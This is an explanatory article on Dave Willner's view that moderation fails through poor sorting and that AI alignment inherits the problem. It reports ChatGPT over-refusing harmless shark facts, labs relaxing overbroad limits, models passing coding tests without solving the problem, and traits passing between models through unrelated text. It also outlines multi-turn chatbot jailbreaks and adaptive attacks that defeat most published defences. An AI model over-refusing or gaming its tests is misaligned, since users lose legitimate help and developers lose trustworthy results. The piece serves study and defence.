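# Dave Willner on what AI developers can learn from content moderation

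## Who is Dave Willner, and why does he think platforms moderate badly?

Dave Willner works in trust and safety, which means preventing and responding to users' abuse of an online service. Much of this work is content moderation, or deciding which posts, pictures or messages break the service's rules and acting on those decisions. Willner wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies and was later the first head of trust and safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He thinks the large platforms moderate badly because they can't sort content well, whereas most of their critics blame the companies' motives. He believes AI developers have taken on the same sorting problem.

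### Career

According to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Willner started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords. He then joined the original team of moderators, wrote the policies and built the team that maintains them. He left in 2013, consulted for start-ups, and joined the home-rental company Airbnb in 2015, where he built the community policy team and took charge of quality and training for the trust staff. In 2021 he left for OpenAI, at first as a consultant.

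Willner became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in February 2022, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down*, and held the post when ChatGPT came out. He resigned in July 2023, citing the strain on his family life, and agreed to stay on as an adviser until the end of the year, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023). He then became a non-resident fellow at Stanford. The Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*, a more recent biography, lists him as a co-founder of Zentropi, which makes CoPE, a small language model that labels content under whatever written policy a customer gives it.

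Willner now sells a moderation tool, and the claim that people moderate badly is part of the case for buying it. He was already making that claim as a Stanford fellow in March 2024, though by then he was also training small models to moderate content. His commercial interest matters most where his word is the only evidence, as it often is.

### The first rules at Facebook

*The New Governors*, by the legal scholar Klonick (2018), is a good outside account of the early years. Klonick interviewed Willner; his wife Charlotte, who moderated at Facebook before he did; and Jud Hoffman, the lawyer who became the company's global policy manager. Klonick also read leaked rulebooks from a contractor. The account is not wholly independent, since much of it comes from the Willners.

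When Willner began, Facebook's moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, "things like Hitler and naked people", with no explanation. Charlotte Willner recalled that her training was mostly to remove whatever made her feel bad in her gut. This worked tolerably while the users and moderators were mostly American students or recent graduates. Then the user base spread abroad, and Facebook opened offices in Dublin and Hyderabad. Willner told Klonick that if you ask forty college students to delete all racist speech, they will not agree on what is racist. In 2009 he wrote most of a new rulebook of roughly 15,000 words, which replaced such judgements with things a moderator could observe. His example was that a company can tell people to delete photographs of orange hats, but not photographs of ugly clothes.

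Klonick describes this as a move from standards to rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. Rules are easier to apply and depend less on the whim of the person applying them, but they catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Under Hoffman's test for threats, for example, moderators removed a post if it specified any three of time, place, method and target. By 2018 the internal document ran to more than eighty pages. The public "Community Standards" came after the internal rules and drew on them.

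Klonick's account supports Willner's on the main point. Willner wrote the rules because vague instructions led different people to different answers.

### Values and classification

Willner gave his fullest diagnosis in a talk at Harvard on 21 March 2024, and Iyer (2024) published a lightly edited text of it in *Transcript*. He compared the public argument over social media to the theological problem of evil, the puzzle of how a good and all-powerful God could allow suffering. If Mark Zuckerberg is good and fully controls Facebook, why do bad things happen to people there? Willner thinks the mistake is to assume full control. He said the companies are "very far from omnipotent", because they are not good at the basic task. He allowed that they may also be indifferent, greedy or malicious, which are the popular explanations.

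He divides that task into two steps. The first is choosing values, for instance that breastfeeding mothers may post photographs of themselves with their babies, and the second is classification, which means sorting each item by whether it breaks a written policy. Willner calls the public's preoccupation with values "bikeshedding", after the story of a nuclear plant's board that talks at length about the colour of the bicycle shed because everyone can have a view on colours and few understand reactor safety. He says the sorting is so poor that it "dominates any possible set of values".

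His clearest example is the reclaimed slur. It is easy to agree that members of a group may use a word among themselves that outsiders use as an insult, but to apply that exception a moderator has to know who belongs to the group, whom they are addressing and what the conversation is about. A reported post may show none of this. Hoffman described the same problem to Klonick. Banning the worst American racial slur outright would have been insensitive to Black Americans, not banning it would have let people use it as hate speech, and only context distinguished the acceptable uses from the hateful ones.

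Breastfeeding photographs are a less clear example. Willner thought that whether mothers should be able to post them was hardly an interesting policy question, and that the hard part was getting a moderation system to distinguish consistently between nudity that counts as breastfeeding and nudity that does not. But Klonick reports that users were criticising the removals as early as 2008, and that Facebook changed what triggered a removal over the years, partly because of a campaign by women whose pictures it had taken down. This suggests that people disagreed about the rule itself as well as about how to apply it to particular pictures.

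The "Napalm Girl" photograph, a Pulitzer Prize-winning picture of a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked after a napalm attack, fits Willner's claim least well. He dates the dispute to 2015, but it broke out in September 2016, when Facebook removed the picture from the accounts of a Norwegian author, a newspaper and finally the prime minister, Erna Solberg. Willner argues that everybody would want Pulitzer-winning photographs on Facebook, but that the company can only keep them there if every moderator knows which photographs have won. Yet the moderators had sorted this one as the company had taught them to. *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016) reported that two former employees told Reuters that trainers had used this picture as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her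 consent. WAMC (2016) reported that a person had flagged the post and another person, inside the company, had deleted it, with no algorithm involved. Senior executives then overruled the policy. Facebook described this as a decision about values in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), which said that the value of letting people share an iconic image outweighed "the value of protecting the community by removal".

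Willner's point is still partly right. Once the executives had decided to allow pictures of historical importance, moderators needed a way to recognise them, and Facebook had cited this difficulty when it first defended the removal. But prizewinning photographs are few enough to list, and by 2016 software could already detect copies of listed pictures. The harder problem is recognising important pictures that nobody has listed yet.

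### Why people sort inconsistently

Willner's first reason is that moderators have to work from memory. Nobody who makes a thousand decisions a day can consult a hundred-page treatise on hate speech for each one, so he puts the longest usable policy at five or six pages. The policies from his own career were much longer. One draft ran to 15,000 words, which must have been about thirty pages, and its successor passed eighty. He would presumably answer that moderators never used those documents as written, which is another of his reasons. People read the rules once, apply them a few times, and form a rough private version that is good enough to keep them out of trouble with their boss. When the policy changes, their private version lags behind.

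To apply some categories, moderators must already have knowledge that no rulebook can supply. "There's no art pixels," Willner said at Harvard, meaning that nothing visible in a picture makes it art. Nor does anything visible in a name show whether it is somebody's real name. Willner remarks that people can acquire this kind of knowledge, but that is what a PhD is for, and moderation is hourly work.

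Willner accepts that the trauma of moderation work is real, but he thinks the boredom gets too little attention. Many of the items moderators see break no rule, and he likens the work to staring at white noise on a television in case something meaningful appears. Over eight or twelve hours, moderators get tired and make mistakes. A day later they can rarely remember why they made a decision, so nobody can trace the mistake to its cause.

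Willner thinks the reason people find hardest to accept is that moderators have no shared common sense to fall back on. His evidence is two stories from Facebook.

The first concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Facebook was helping to build the databases behind PhotoDNA, software that gives each known abuse image a numerical signature so that platforms can recognise copies. Twelve full-time employees, from universities such as Stanford and Harvard, had spent a year reporting this material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for it. Willner and his colleagues asked them to decide independently which material to report. They agreed about 40% of the time. Willner added that agreement is worse on most other subjects.

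Willner did not say what the 40% measures, but he probably meant that all twelve people gave the same answer on 40% of the items. It cannot be the average rate of agreement between pairs of people, because even if the twelve split evenly between two choices, 30 of the 66 possible pairs would agree, which is 45%. Unanimity among twelve people is hard to reach. If each person independently gave the group's usual answer with probability *p*, and every item was equally hard, all twelve would give that answer with probability *p*¹², which equals 0.4 when *p* is about 0.93. So the result is compatible with twelve fairly careful people who each strayed on about one item in fourteen. That would still be serious on a platform whose users, by Klonick's figures, report over a million items a day, since 7% of a million is 70,000 doubtful decisions. But it would also mean that the group agreed more than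 Willner's summary of the exercise, "No consensus", suggests.

The second story is about when Facebook first outsourced decisions on nudity to a team in India. The rules listed particular things to remove, plus anything else sexually explicit. The moderators immediately began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

Both stories are Willner's recollections, not findings from published studies. Hoffman also described the Indian one to Klonick, saying that within a day or two the company saw a spike of wrong decisions, with the team removing pictures of open-mouth kissing. Klonick traces the problem to a catch-all at the bottom of the list, which told moderators to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic to them. The rules on nudity itself were fairly clear-cut, because a moderator could check for visible features. The catch-all brought back the old gut test,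 but these moderators had different gut reactions. Better drafting could fix a good part of that problem.

It is less clear whether training could fix the rest. "It all comes down to training," said Sasha Rosse, who worked with Willner to train the first Hyderabad team. Klonick agrees, and cites experiments in which the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people legal problems designed to trigger political bias. Judges largely agreed with one another, and lawyers did so to a lesser degree, while law students and members of the public followed their politics. This shows that people can learn to set their own reactions aside, but the people who did it best were judges, who have decades of schooling and practice and do not decide a thousand cases a day.

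Willner also thinks that neither training nor machinery will fully fix moderation, because everyday language depends on context that the moderator lacks. If one person calls another an elephant, the word might mean old, wrinkly, fat, wise or Republican, and only the two of them know which.

### The work and the workers

Willner likens how moderation is organised to piecework in the early industrial revolution, when machines spun yarn but people still knitted socks at home to a set specification. Software now carries speech to billions of readers with no human help, but people still judge it one item at a time. Facebook's first front-line moderators were recent graduates around San Francisco. By the time Klonick wrote, moderators typically worked in call centres in the Philippines, India, Ireland, Mexico, Turkey or Eastern Europe, many of them for contractors. To catch inconsistency, Facebook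 often gave the same item to several moderators, and a more senior moderator reassessed it if they disagreed.

Willner says that moderators are notably poorly paid and that the material is distressing. He also says, as outsiders do less often, that the work is alienating, because moderators have strong moral feelings about what they see but must apply somebody else's morality all day. He thinks this is unavoidable, since the point is for everyone to reach the same answer. People who can find better work take it. In Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams, the average stay was about nine months. Willner gives no source for that figure, but he was well placed to know it because he ran quality and training there. Moderators gain little expertise in that time, and the company is always teaching beginners rules that may change again before they leave.

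This partly weakens Willner's own diagnosis. If moderators sort badly partly because they leave, and leave partly because the pay is poor, then money explains some of the failure, and the charge of greed that he set aside is relevant again. Willner thinks some of the low pay is probably inevitable at such a scale. When pressed on the companies' motives in the question session of *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (Willner, 2024), which survives in a rough machine transcript, he agreed that they should probably invest more, but doubted that any amount of spending on the older technology would have produced a result people loved. The CSAM exercise is his best evidence for this, because low pay and inexperience cannot explain disagreement among permanent staff with a year's practice. The exercise is also part of why he would rather hand the front-line work to machines than improve its conditions.

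### Classifiers that copy people

Platforms used software to help moderate content well before large language models. The simplest programs apply fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words. Trained classifiers are more capable. People label thousands or tens of thousands of posts, and the classifier learns statistical patterns that predict which label a person would give a new post. Willner grants that classifiers are fast, do a pretty good job much of the time, and spare people from looking at a lot of vile material. But he objects that they never read a policy and apply it, as a moderator is supposed to do. They reproduce the outcomes of earlier human decisions, including their faults.

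He puts this a little too strongly. Careless slips tend to average out when a program learns from many labels, but errors that moderators share do not. A classifier trained on the first week's decisions from India would have learned to label kissing as pornography. When moderators split evenly over some kind of post, the program has no settled answer to learn.

Such a classifier also gives no reasons for its decisions. It returns only a score, say 95%, for how closely a post resembles earlier violations, so engineers have little information to help them correct its mistakes, and the person who wrote the post has no reasoning to dispute. It is also slow to change. After each policy revision, moderators have to learn the new rule and then label new examples before engineers can retrain the classifier. Willner says this is why platforms' automated systems typically lag behind the policies that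 the companies say they enforce.

### The objection from law

A law professor from the University of Toronto, speaking from the audience at Harvard, questioned whether values and classification can be separated. The professor was sympathetic to Willner's general direction and had heard from colleagues how well the newest models classify. But lawyers apply broad rules to particular facts, and in their experience this involves value judgements at every level. Two judges can both understand a rule and still disagree about whether it covers a case, and there may be no right answer. A court settles the matter for a time, and people accept the settlement as long as they regard the process as legitimate. A model could settle matters too, and engineers could study how it does so, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to accept the result.

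Facebook's own history gives the objection some support. Klonick reports that by 2012 the company had reduced many of its difficulties with hate speech to one distinction. Users could attack institutions, including religions and countries, but not the people who belonged to them, so moderators left up "I hate Islam" and removed "I hate Muslims". Moderators can apply that rule very consistently, but it is also a judgement about how much protection believers deserve, which a small team in California made for users everywhere. Willner himself told Klonick that Facebook's mission of openness was not culturally neutral. The objection may also apply to the CSAM exercise. Willner treats the disagreements as failures to sort, but some of the twelve may have differed over where the line should be, and more practice at sorting would not have settled that.

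Willner agreed with the professor's point about legitimacy and conceded that values and implementation cannot be fully separated. He mentioned experiments in which AI models gather people's preferences and combine them into proposed rules, which might make consultation practical on a large scale, though he said this was not his field. He still defended a narrower claim, that carrying out instructions, whatever they are, has a technical component that people can do well or badly, and that platforms' inability to do it well is a big part of the problem. He added that some court processes will not work at the scale of social media.

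The narrower claim is sound, and the Indian episode supports it, since the people who wrote the rules had never meant to ban kissing. But it is much weaker than the claim that classification dominates any possible set of values. Better classification under Facebook's 2016 policy would only have removed the napalm photograph more reliably. Willner said in the talk that as companies get better at classification, the choice of values will start to matter more, and people will fight about it more.

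## Which moderation problems does he see in AI models?

Partway through his Harvard talk, Willner remarked "as an aside" that every problem he had just described also affects AI alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. The remark takes up only a few paragraphs of Iyer's text, and Willner did not explain several steps in his reasoning.

### Training as sorting

Willner sees moderation's problems in reinforcement learning from feedback, which he called the primary technique for alignment. Developers collect prompts and responses that show the behaviour they want, then use a mathematical procedure to make the model "ape" it. Somebody has to decide which responses are worth copying. That is a classification task, because it means judging whether a text meets a standard, and Willner infers that it goes wrong in the same ways as moderation. If the standard is vague,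 or the judges read it differently, the model learns from their inconsistent judgments.

*AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, sets out the usual steps for training a language model on feedback. When the feedback comes from people, they compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. When the feedback comes from AI, another model scores the responses against a written set of principles, and its scores replace the human judgments. Willner's point is that something has to sort the responses in both cases.

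Simple disagreement between raters probably does less damage here than Willner implies. If raters split evenly over a pair of responses, the reward model learns to score the two about equally, and training doesn't push the language model toward either one. A misreading that most raters share is worse, because the reward model learns it as firmly as it would a correct judgement, and the language model may then apply it to prompts that no rater saw.

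### Sharks and Gemini

Willner described a model applying a lesson too broadly while he was at OpenAI. When the company first launched ChatGPT, he said, it would not tell people facts about sharks. OpenAI had not wanted it to help anyone plan violence or to describe violence graphically, so it had taught the model that violence was bad, and the model "wildly over-rotated".

Like the Indian moderators who removed pictures of kissing, the model stretched a broad category further than intended. But Willner did not say that anyone had mislabelled a fact about sharks. Even with every label in the training data correct, the model could have drawn the line in the wrong place if the data held too few harmless mentions of violence. In that case OpenAI needed better-chosen examples, and more consistent judges would not have helped. The story rests on Willner's word, but other labs have made similar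 mistakes. Stamos reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relaxed limits on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate use.

His second example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, a month before the talk, it drew historical figures, including German soldiers of the Second World War, with an implausible mix of ethnicities. Google then suspended its generation of pictures of people. Willner, judging from outside the company, thought the cause was "almost certainly" either careless alignment instructions or a careless step that altered users' prompts to correct for problems in the model. He called it simply a failure of classification technique. On this reading, Google wanted variety in pictures of doctors, for example, but failed to separate such requests from those where historical facts determine who should be shown.

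That is plausible, but many of Google's critics objected to the aim as well as the execution. Willner partly acknowledged this later in the talk, when he cited the reaction to Gemini as an early sign that people would fight over the values in AI models. Like the napalm photograph, his example of bad sorting was also a dispute about values.

### How labs train models now

Willner was describing the methods of early 2024. According to Stamos, every major lab in 2026 starts with a governing document, trains the model to follow it, tests the model by attacking it, adds filters and monitors the results. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranks safety first, followed by the company's other guidelines, outside developers' instructions and users' preferences. OpenAI updated it at least five times in 2025. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open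 Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design the constitution.

Labelled examples still matter at several points. Before the main training, classifiers filter the data to remove CSAM, hateful material and text useful for making weapons of mass destruction. People then write or select good responses for the model to imitate, and after that people or models rank the responses it produces. Stamos gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of training on human preferences, and Claude as the example of AI feedback. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old by 2026 standards, so the balance between human and AI feedback may have shifted since.

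A constitution of written principles reduces the number of human judges, but something still has to compare each response with it. Willner recommends a similar approach for platforms, with a model reading the policy and applying it. One of the old weaknesses also remains. Stamos warns that blind spots in the constitution, or in the model that applies it, will spread through the training.

Willner's argument fits less well where a program can check the result. Labs also train models on mathematics problems with known answers and on code that has to pass a test. A clearer content policy would not prevent the failures of this training, such as a model passing the test without solving the problem. The leading labs do not publish how much of a model's behaviour comes from each kind of training. Willner's claim probably holds for what a model will say and what it refuses, but explains much less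 about how it learns to solve problems.

Sorting every example correctly doesn't guarantee a good model either. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) reports a finding by researchers on Anthropic's fellows programme that a language model can pick up traits from text another model wrote, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. Someone checking such examples one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them. So besides classifying each item correctly, as a platform must, a developer has to consider what a model will infer from thousands of acceptable examples taken together.

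### Filters on prompts and answers

Willner said that all the other techniques for controlling a model's output amount to "wrapping content moderation techniques" around what users type and what the model replies. A prompt filter, for example, reads a user's message and decides whether it breaks a policy, as a moderator would. Stamos names OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples, and says that OpenAI uses up to 16% of the computing power that runs its models for a safety model that enforces policy during use.

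One practical difference is that a chatbot's answer appears a word at a time. Zentropi's *Enabling Streaming Classification* points out that a filter that waits for the finished answer acts after the user has read it. A filter that works as the text appears has less text to judge, and "I'm going to" could be followed by "help" or "hurt". The operator has to delay the answer or accept a less certain judgement.

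Willner has since come to think that some filters are so easy to build that a company without one has chosen not to have it. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) described taking about an hour to build a filter that detects requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, and said of platforms that fail to prevent this abuse that "they've decided not to". The filter catches single-word commands, euphemisms, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages, and it ignores requests for new pictures of fictional characters. It performed well on the real examples from X that he had used, but he had not tested it on a second set and expected it to do somewhat worse there.

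He now blames the companies' motives, which he had set aside in 2024, instead of poor sorting. He would say that the tools have improved since then, and he is probably right for this narrow category. He also has a commercial interest in the argument because he sells the tool.

### Persuading a chatbot

An online attendee at the Harvard talk asked how red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do what it should refuse) compares with monitoring social media. Willner answered, "Content is content." People have had Photoshop for years and have uploaded billions of pictures, so a model can produce hardly anything without precedent on social media, and moderators' experience carries over.

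He thought red teaming a chatbot was different from testing a social network. Testers of a social network try to get forbidden material past its defences, while testers of a chatbot try to "convince slash bully" it, over many turns of conversation, into producing something its makers have taught it to refuse. Platforms do deal with abuse that unfolds over a conversation, such as grooming and romance scams, but there the abuser targets another user rather than the company's own product.

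A filter that reads each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of them when a forbidden request builds up gradually. An attacker can also start again as often as they like. Stamos says that Anthropic's testers make 200 or more attempts for each type of attack. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances are probably better.

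Stamos also cites a 2025 exercise in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against such attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the company's own filters, states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

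Red teaming can also harm the people who do it, as moderation can. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares the two kinds of work, including their effects on workers' well-being, and calls for research to help AI companies avoid repeating recent mistakes.

### Automated attack and defence

Willner called moderation an "adversarial space". He thinks the public can help set broad rules. But he also thinks that with three and a half billion people online, companies are constantly responding to attacks, so they cannot seek consensus on every change of wording.

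Another questioner suggested that AI would make this worse. Attackers could generate text and images in bulk, learn what the system rejects, and keep pushing until it allowed more. Willner first answered that most AI systems do not learn from their users, so interaction alone will not change what they allow, and designers can choose to keep it that way. But this does not stop attackers from learning what the system rejects, which is easier when the filter never changes because anything that gets through once will get through again.

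His second answer was that attackers would certainly automate, and that people could not respond quickly enough at that scale without automating too. "The arms race is upon us," he said, so "better start building battleships", and he joked that this had never ended badly.

By 2026 Willner was automating part of the defence with a prototype AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. He needed examples of what people type to build the filter for undressing requests and did not want to read through them, so he had the agent find them. He spent more time on the agent than on drafting the policy. An attacker could use a similar agent to collect wordings that get past a filter, and needs only one that works. If Willner is right about the new tools, the defender's advantage is being able to close a gap by editing a document instead of retraining a classifier.

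### Have AI companies learned from social media?

Willner said in 2024 that the AI companies had very different histories. Google already owned a lot of social media, while OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups. He said that trust and safety staff had moved into AI, that the companies understood why they needed them, and that the field was "not starting over in quite the same way". But the start-ups still had to build organisations that could do trust and safety work.

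Some of that has happened. *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026) reports that Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust and safety organisation, argued at the profession's conference that AI safety is the next stage of the same work. David Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, described how the company considers who might misuse a model, from sophisticated criminals to "chaos actors" and well-meaning people who misuse it by accident. Anthropic tries to deal with risks before release because retraining a model is slow and expensive, as it was for platforms retraining their classifiers.

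The labs also advertise jobs similar to those on a platform's policy team. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) describes a job for a policy manager covering chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. According to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*, the duties include designing the rules for how models answer prompts on these subjects and responding to signs of escalation in real time.

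The evidence on staff is more mixed. The Information reported that Orr had worked on Google's voice assistant and that his predecessor, Vinay Rao, had left for ROOST, a non-profit that develops online safety tools. According to Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media*, many jobs overseeing AI go to compliance professionals instead of experienced trust and safety staff. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who used to work on safety at TikTok, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with putting subject experts on their internal safety teams. But Vykhrest also finds that people in trust and safety and in AI safety often hold separate conversations and do not share what they have learned.

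It is also unclear how much capacity the labs have built. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. The merger might bring safety staff closer to decisions about training, but frequent departures make it harder to build the lasting capacity that Willner said the start-ups needed.

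Platformer describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and the withdrawal of platform policies against hate speech and propaganda. AI companies can hire the people who lost their jobs, but they could also make similar cuts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Stamos separates AI risks by who causes the harm. In misuse, a person uses the model as a tool, much as an abuser uses a social network, and Willner's experience applies fairly directly. In alignment failures, the system itself pursues the wrong goal, a problem moderators have never had to consider with websites. Developers can use classification to determine which of a model's answers were acceptable, but not whether the model will behave the same way in situations its training didn't cover.

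Vykhrest makes a related point about AI agents. Social media mostly spread what users made, whereas the newest AI systems generate material, make decisions and act on them. An agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, so a policy written for single items would miss it. OpenAI's testing has also moved beyond content. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* notes that one of the company's public challenges did not focus on the harms that trust and safety staff usually raise.

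Even some harms to ordinary users do not come from any single piece of content. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations* argues that clear rules about problem speech are necessary but not sufficient, partly because chatbots can take the place of human intimacy. Someone could come to depend on a chatbot without receiving a message that breaks a rule. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* goes further and argues that deciding whether to remove each piece of content was the wrong approach even for social media.

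Moderation also depends on somebody running the service. Facebook could change a rule and apply it to every user, even if it did so badly, because every post passed through its computers. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can improve the next version but cannot correct the copies people already have.

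## How precise must a written policy be, and can a model follow it?

Willner wants a language model to read a platform's written policy and apply it directly to each item. This can only work if the policy determines what should happen to the item, so much of his advice is about how to write the policy.

### Writing what the reader can check

At Harvard, Willner said that policies often fail when they depend on something the person applying them cannot see. His example was a person's intent in uploading a picture. The uploader may have meant to mock, warn or boast, but the moderator has only the picture. A usable rule must therefore be based on features of the item itself.

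Willner described platforms' published standards as more or less public relations for the real, internal rules, which are extremely detailed because thousands of people have to apply them separately and reach the same answer. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) adds that platforms largely forbid front-line reviewers to use discretion, so policy writers try to cover every exception in advance. Willner says people cannot work from a very long policy, but the largest models can take in hundreds of pages at once.

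To take an invented example, "Remove posts that harass other users" is a vague rule. A version based on observable features might be "Remove a post if it names or addresses a particular person and either insults that person's looks, intelligence or family, or wishes them harm. Keep a post that only criticises something the person did, or that reports an insult somebody else made."

| Invented post | Vague rule | Observable rule |
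|---|---|---|
| "Sam, you're as thick as a brick." | Depends on whether the reader sees abuse or a joke between friends | Remove, because it insults a named person's intelligence |
| "Sam told me I was too ugly to go on stage." | Some readers would remove it for the insult | Keep, because it reports somebody else's insult |
| "Lovely to see you outside your flat again this morning, Sam." | Some readers would suspect stalking | Keep, because it contains no insult and wishes no harm |

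Two people using the observable rule should agree on all three posts. But they would remove a joke between friends and keep what may be a stalker's message. The writer could add a ban on saying where a person lives or was seen, though that would also remove a post from someone who enjoyed bumping into Sam at a concert.

Real policies involve many more such choices. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy*, produced in partnership with Zentropi, describes how the child-safety organisation drafted rules on teenage self-harm and suicide. Vys set four outcomes, from removal to normal display, and wrote one policy for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17. Under the policy for ages 13 to 15, a platform removes posts expressing active suicidal thoughts. Under the policy for ages 13 to 17, it puts them behind a warning and keeps them out of recommendations and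 search results. Vys chose the stricter rule partly as a precaution, because research has not shown that stories of recovery help younger teenagers. To draft precise rules, Vys had to argue about values separately for each category.

### From policy to label

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), which lists Willner in its acknowledgements, describes the basic procedure. A policy expert writes the rules and labels a small "golden set" of examples. The model then labels the same examples using the policy, without seeing the expert's answers. The expert looks at the disagreements, asks the model to explain its labels, rewrites whatever was ambiguous and runs the test again. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. In the invented example, the expert would have marked the message about Sam's flat for removal, the model would have kept it because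 it contained no insult, and the expert would have seen which clause was missing.

Once the policy is ready, the operator sends its full text to the model with every new item. Willner says this reduces hallucination, or confident invention, because the model works from a document instead of from memory. He doesn't think it matters for this purpose whether the model is truly reasoning, since its "reason shaped answers" help a writer correct the policy. He recalls one that persuaded him he had mislabeled an item under the policy he supplied.

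In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a technical report on two later moderation models, OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. A policy writer can check the reason a model gives for a label by editing the clause it cites and seeing whether the label changes.

Willner first tried this in August 2022, when OpenAI's staff got access to GPT-4. Within a week or two, he said, he and some engineers got the model's decisions to match his more than 90% of the time. He published no test set and did not say what share of the items broke the rules. If only a tenth did, a program that approved everything would also have matched his decisions 90% of the time.

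By January 2024, Willner was more guarded. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) called the method "quite brittle" and said that models tended to lose track of long instructions. They recommended six practices based on their own experiments, but gave no measurements. Their advice included using headings and lists, telling the model to work step by step, defining each key term once and reusing it, splitting broad categories into narrow ones, and stating what each category includes and excludes.

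Willner and Chakrabarti also compared the categories in a policy to a series of sieves, because a model tends to stop at the first one that fits. They advised putting the most common categories first, and putting a narrow category before any broader one that contains it, such as CSAM before sexual content.

They admitted such documents are onerous to write and hard for people to read. Even their own sample policy has an error, because its list of what counts as hate-crime text ends with an item that does not count. They also said general-purpose models were too slow and expensive for live moderation, and predicted that specialised ones would solve this.

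### How Zentropi trained CoPE

CoPE is their attempt at such a model. They built it partly for speed and cost, but also because, as Willner wrote in his 2026 article, even the best general models tend to label content in line with their own safety training. Their developers have already taught them what counts as hateful or dangerous, so a platform with a narrower or broader rule may get labels based on the developer's definition instead of its own. The moderators in India similarly fell back on their own sense of what was explicit.

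To prevent this, Zentropi used what it calls Contradictory Example Training. Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of text and the correct label under that policy. The same text appears under several policies that require different labels. If a post breaks two of five policies, a model that ignores the policies and always gives the post the same label can be right at most three times in five. It can only do better by using the wording of each policy. The team wrote a moderate policy for each subject, then four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made versions that differed in a single definition, such as whether the rule protected a particular group, which gave roughly 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects.

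The method needs policies that give one clear answer for each text, and many correct labels. Zentropi produced both with a procedure called Binocular Labeling. A person drafted a policy, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rewrote it in different words with the same meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool running on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under each wording. The team read only the texts where the two labels differed, corrected those labels and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

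F1 is a common score for classifiers. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall (*R*) is the share of violations that the classifier flags. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

Binocular Labeling works well for finding ambiguous wording, but less well for checking whether the labels are right. If GPT-4 misread both versions of a policy in the same way, the labels matched and nobody reviewed them. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their policies must produce agreement of at least 0.9 among people, but the procedure they describe measures agreement between two sets of GPT-4 labels. GPT-4 also had its own safety training, which may have introduced some of the leanings Willner wanted to avoid into CoPE's training data.

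### Test results

The first CoPE model is a modified version of Google's Gemma 2 and has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zentropi's founders and their co-authors tested it on texts and policy variants they had kept out of training. The table shows the F1 scores from Chakrabarti and colleagues' paper as percentages. A dash means the paper gives no score. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma are classifiers with built-in categories.

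| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

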